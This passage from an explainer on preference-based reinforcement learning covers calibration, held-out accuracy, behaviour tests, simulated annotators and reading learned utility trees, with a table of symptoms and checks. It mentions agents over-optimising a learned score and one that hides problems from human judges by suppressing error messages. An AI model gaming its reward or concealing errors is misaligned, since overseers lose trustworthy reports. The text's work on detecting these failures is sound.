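The next check is calibration, meaning that when the function gives a choice an 80% chance, people make that choice about 80% of the time. Doubling every utility leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the predicted chance of A over B from 73% to 88%, which would not match the supervisor's answers. Doubling the utilities also has the same effect on training as halving β, so an overconfident function pushes the agent further from its starting policy than the engineer intended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring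 calibration and held-out accuracy during training, and looking at the examples with the most extreme scores.

Neither test guarantees good behaviour. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 possible routes, and the utility function ranks them all correctly except the worst one, which crosses a dangerous ramp and which it ranks first. Only 0.2% of pairs include that route, so the function ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but the agent takes the ramp every time. If nobody had driven that route when the comparisons were made, no held-out pair would include it, and held-out accuracy would be 100%.

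Something similar happened with the drawers. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The average hid this problem because wrong-drawer failures made up just 17% of all failures, and successes outscored the rest about 91% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also gives an example in which a score looks predictive before training, but training on it lowers the share of acceptable results. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri and others for the general point that a small prediction error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

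### Testing the behaviour

An engineer therefore has to run the trained agent and measure what it does without using the learned score. For the delivery robot, that means counting minutes, near-misses and completed deliveries. The engineer should also ask annotators to compare new pairs drawn from the trained agent's behaviour, since the learned utility often predicts preferences less accurately on those pairs.

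Luo and colleagues show that part of this test can be done before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by its outcome, and check whether any kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a task of stacking a red cube on a block, the check predicted a problem in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer then raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and cut it to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. Its main weakness is that it can only test for failures someone has already thought of.

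In the last test, people who played no part in fitting the utility function compare the new agent with an earlier one, without knowing which is which. They may notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a robot that delivers on time but startles everyone it passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such human judgements for language models, along with safety tests and prompts designed to cause failures. Human judges can still miss problems that the agent hides, as in the example of the suppressed error messages.

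### Simulated annotators

Few PBRL papers rely mainly on human judgement, because it is slow and expensive. Researchers usually take a task with a known reward, have a program answer comparisons according to that reward, and score the trained agent with the same reward. Early programs never made mistakes, but in 2021 Lee and colleagues introduced six simulated annotators, five of them with a built-in imperfection.

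| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle but reverses 10% of its choices |
| Skip | Declines to compare two clips if both are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a step ten steps before the last counts 35% as much |

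PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal annotators but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On a four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal led to better agents than Oracle, so forcing an answer to every question can make the agent worse. Lee and colleagues changed only one thing at a time and acknowledge that perhaps none of these annotators behaves exactly like a real person. The later tests with patterned errors addressed part of this problem.

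Recent work still depends heavily on simulation. All the robot-control answers in *SP3O* came from the true reward, as did those in the tests of UBP2. In the main experiments on PAWS, an expert policy supplied the answers, and people answered for only two of the 14 tasks. Wang and colleagues used human answers for their source tasks, but they judged success by the simulator's measures and checked the labels for new tasks against the simulator's reward.

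Such experiments allow fair comparisons between algorithms, because researchers can measure how close each agent comes to the target. But they mostly show that a method can recover a reward somebody has already written. PBRL is most useful when nobody can write one, and there is much less evidence that it works in those cases.

### Reading what the function learned

An engineer can sometimes find a fault by reading the utility function. This is possible with Bewley and Lecue's decision trees, which give each region of states and actions a fixed utility.

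In one experiment, 62 people compared recordings of a simulated car that was supposed to drive to a goal. The agent trained from these comparisons sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The first questions in the tree sensibly gave the highest utility to being very close to the goal, but later ones penalised leaving a narrow strip around the car's starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal.

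The penalty for leaving the strip came from the recordings. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was straight ahead, and most successful runs stayed inside the strip. Staying inside was a side effect of success, but the fitted utility rewarded it as if it were a cause. More balanced recordings would have helped, as would collecting new comparisons while the agent was learning.

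Bewley and Lecue also multiplied the time the agent spent in each region by the region's utility. This shows where the agent's score came from, which a single learning curve would not. By the 50th attempt, the agent had learned to avoid two penalised regions. It then collected most of its score from two regions with moderate utilities and never made the goal its first priority.

A tree is easier to read when it splits on quantities that people understand, such as distance and speed. An engineer would learn very little from splits on individual pixels. For neural networks, the practical substitute is to look at the highest-scoring clips and ask whether people would choose them too.

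### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the agent gets no better | Over-optimisation | Have people compare the agent with an earlier version |
| Success and one kind of failure rise together | The function scores that failure above the average attempt | Score the starting policy's attempts separately for each outcome |
| Held-out accuracy is high but the agent behaves badly | The comparisons don't cover what the agent now does | Measure accuracy on new pairs from the trained agent |
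| The agent moves too far from its starting policy | The utilities are too large, or β is too small | Compare predicted and actual choice rates |
| Learning becomes unstable after new answers arrive | The replay buffer contains old scores | Rescore the buffer and train again |
| The function ranks segments well but the agent picks poor actions | The answers don't determine the utilities of single steps | Train on segment totals and see whether the agent improves |
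| The agent goes round in circles or never finishes | The zero point is wrong, for example because an advantage serves as the reward | Add up the score for one full loop |
| A personalised agent treats everyone alike | The user vectors carry no information | Reverse one person's answers and see whether the vector changes |
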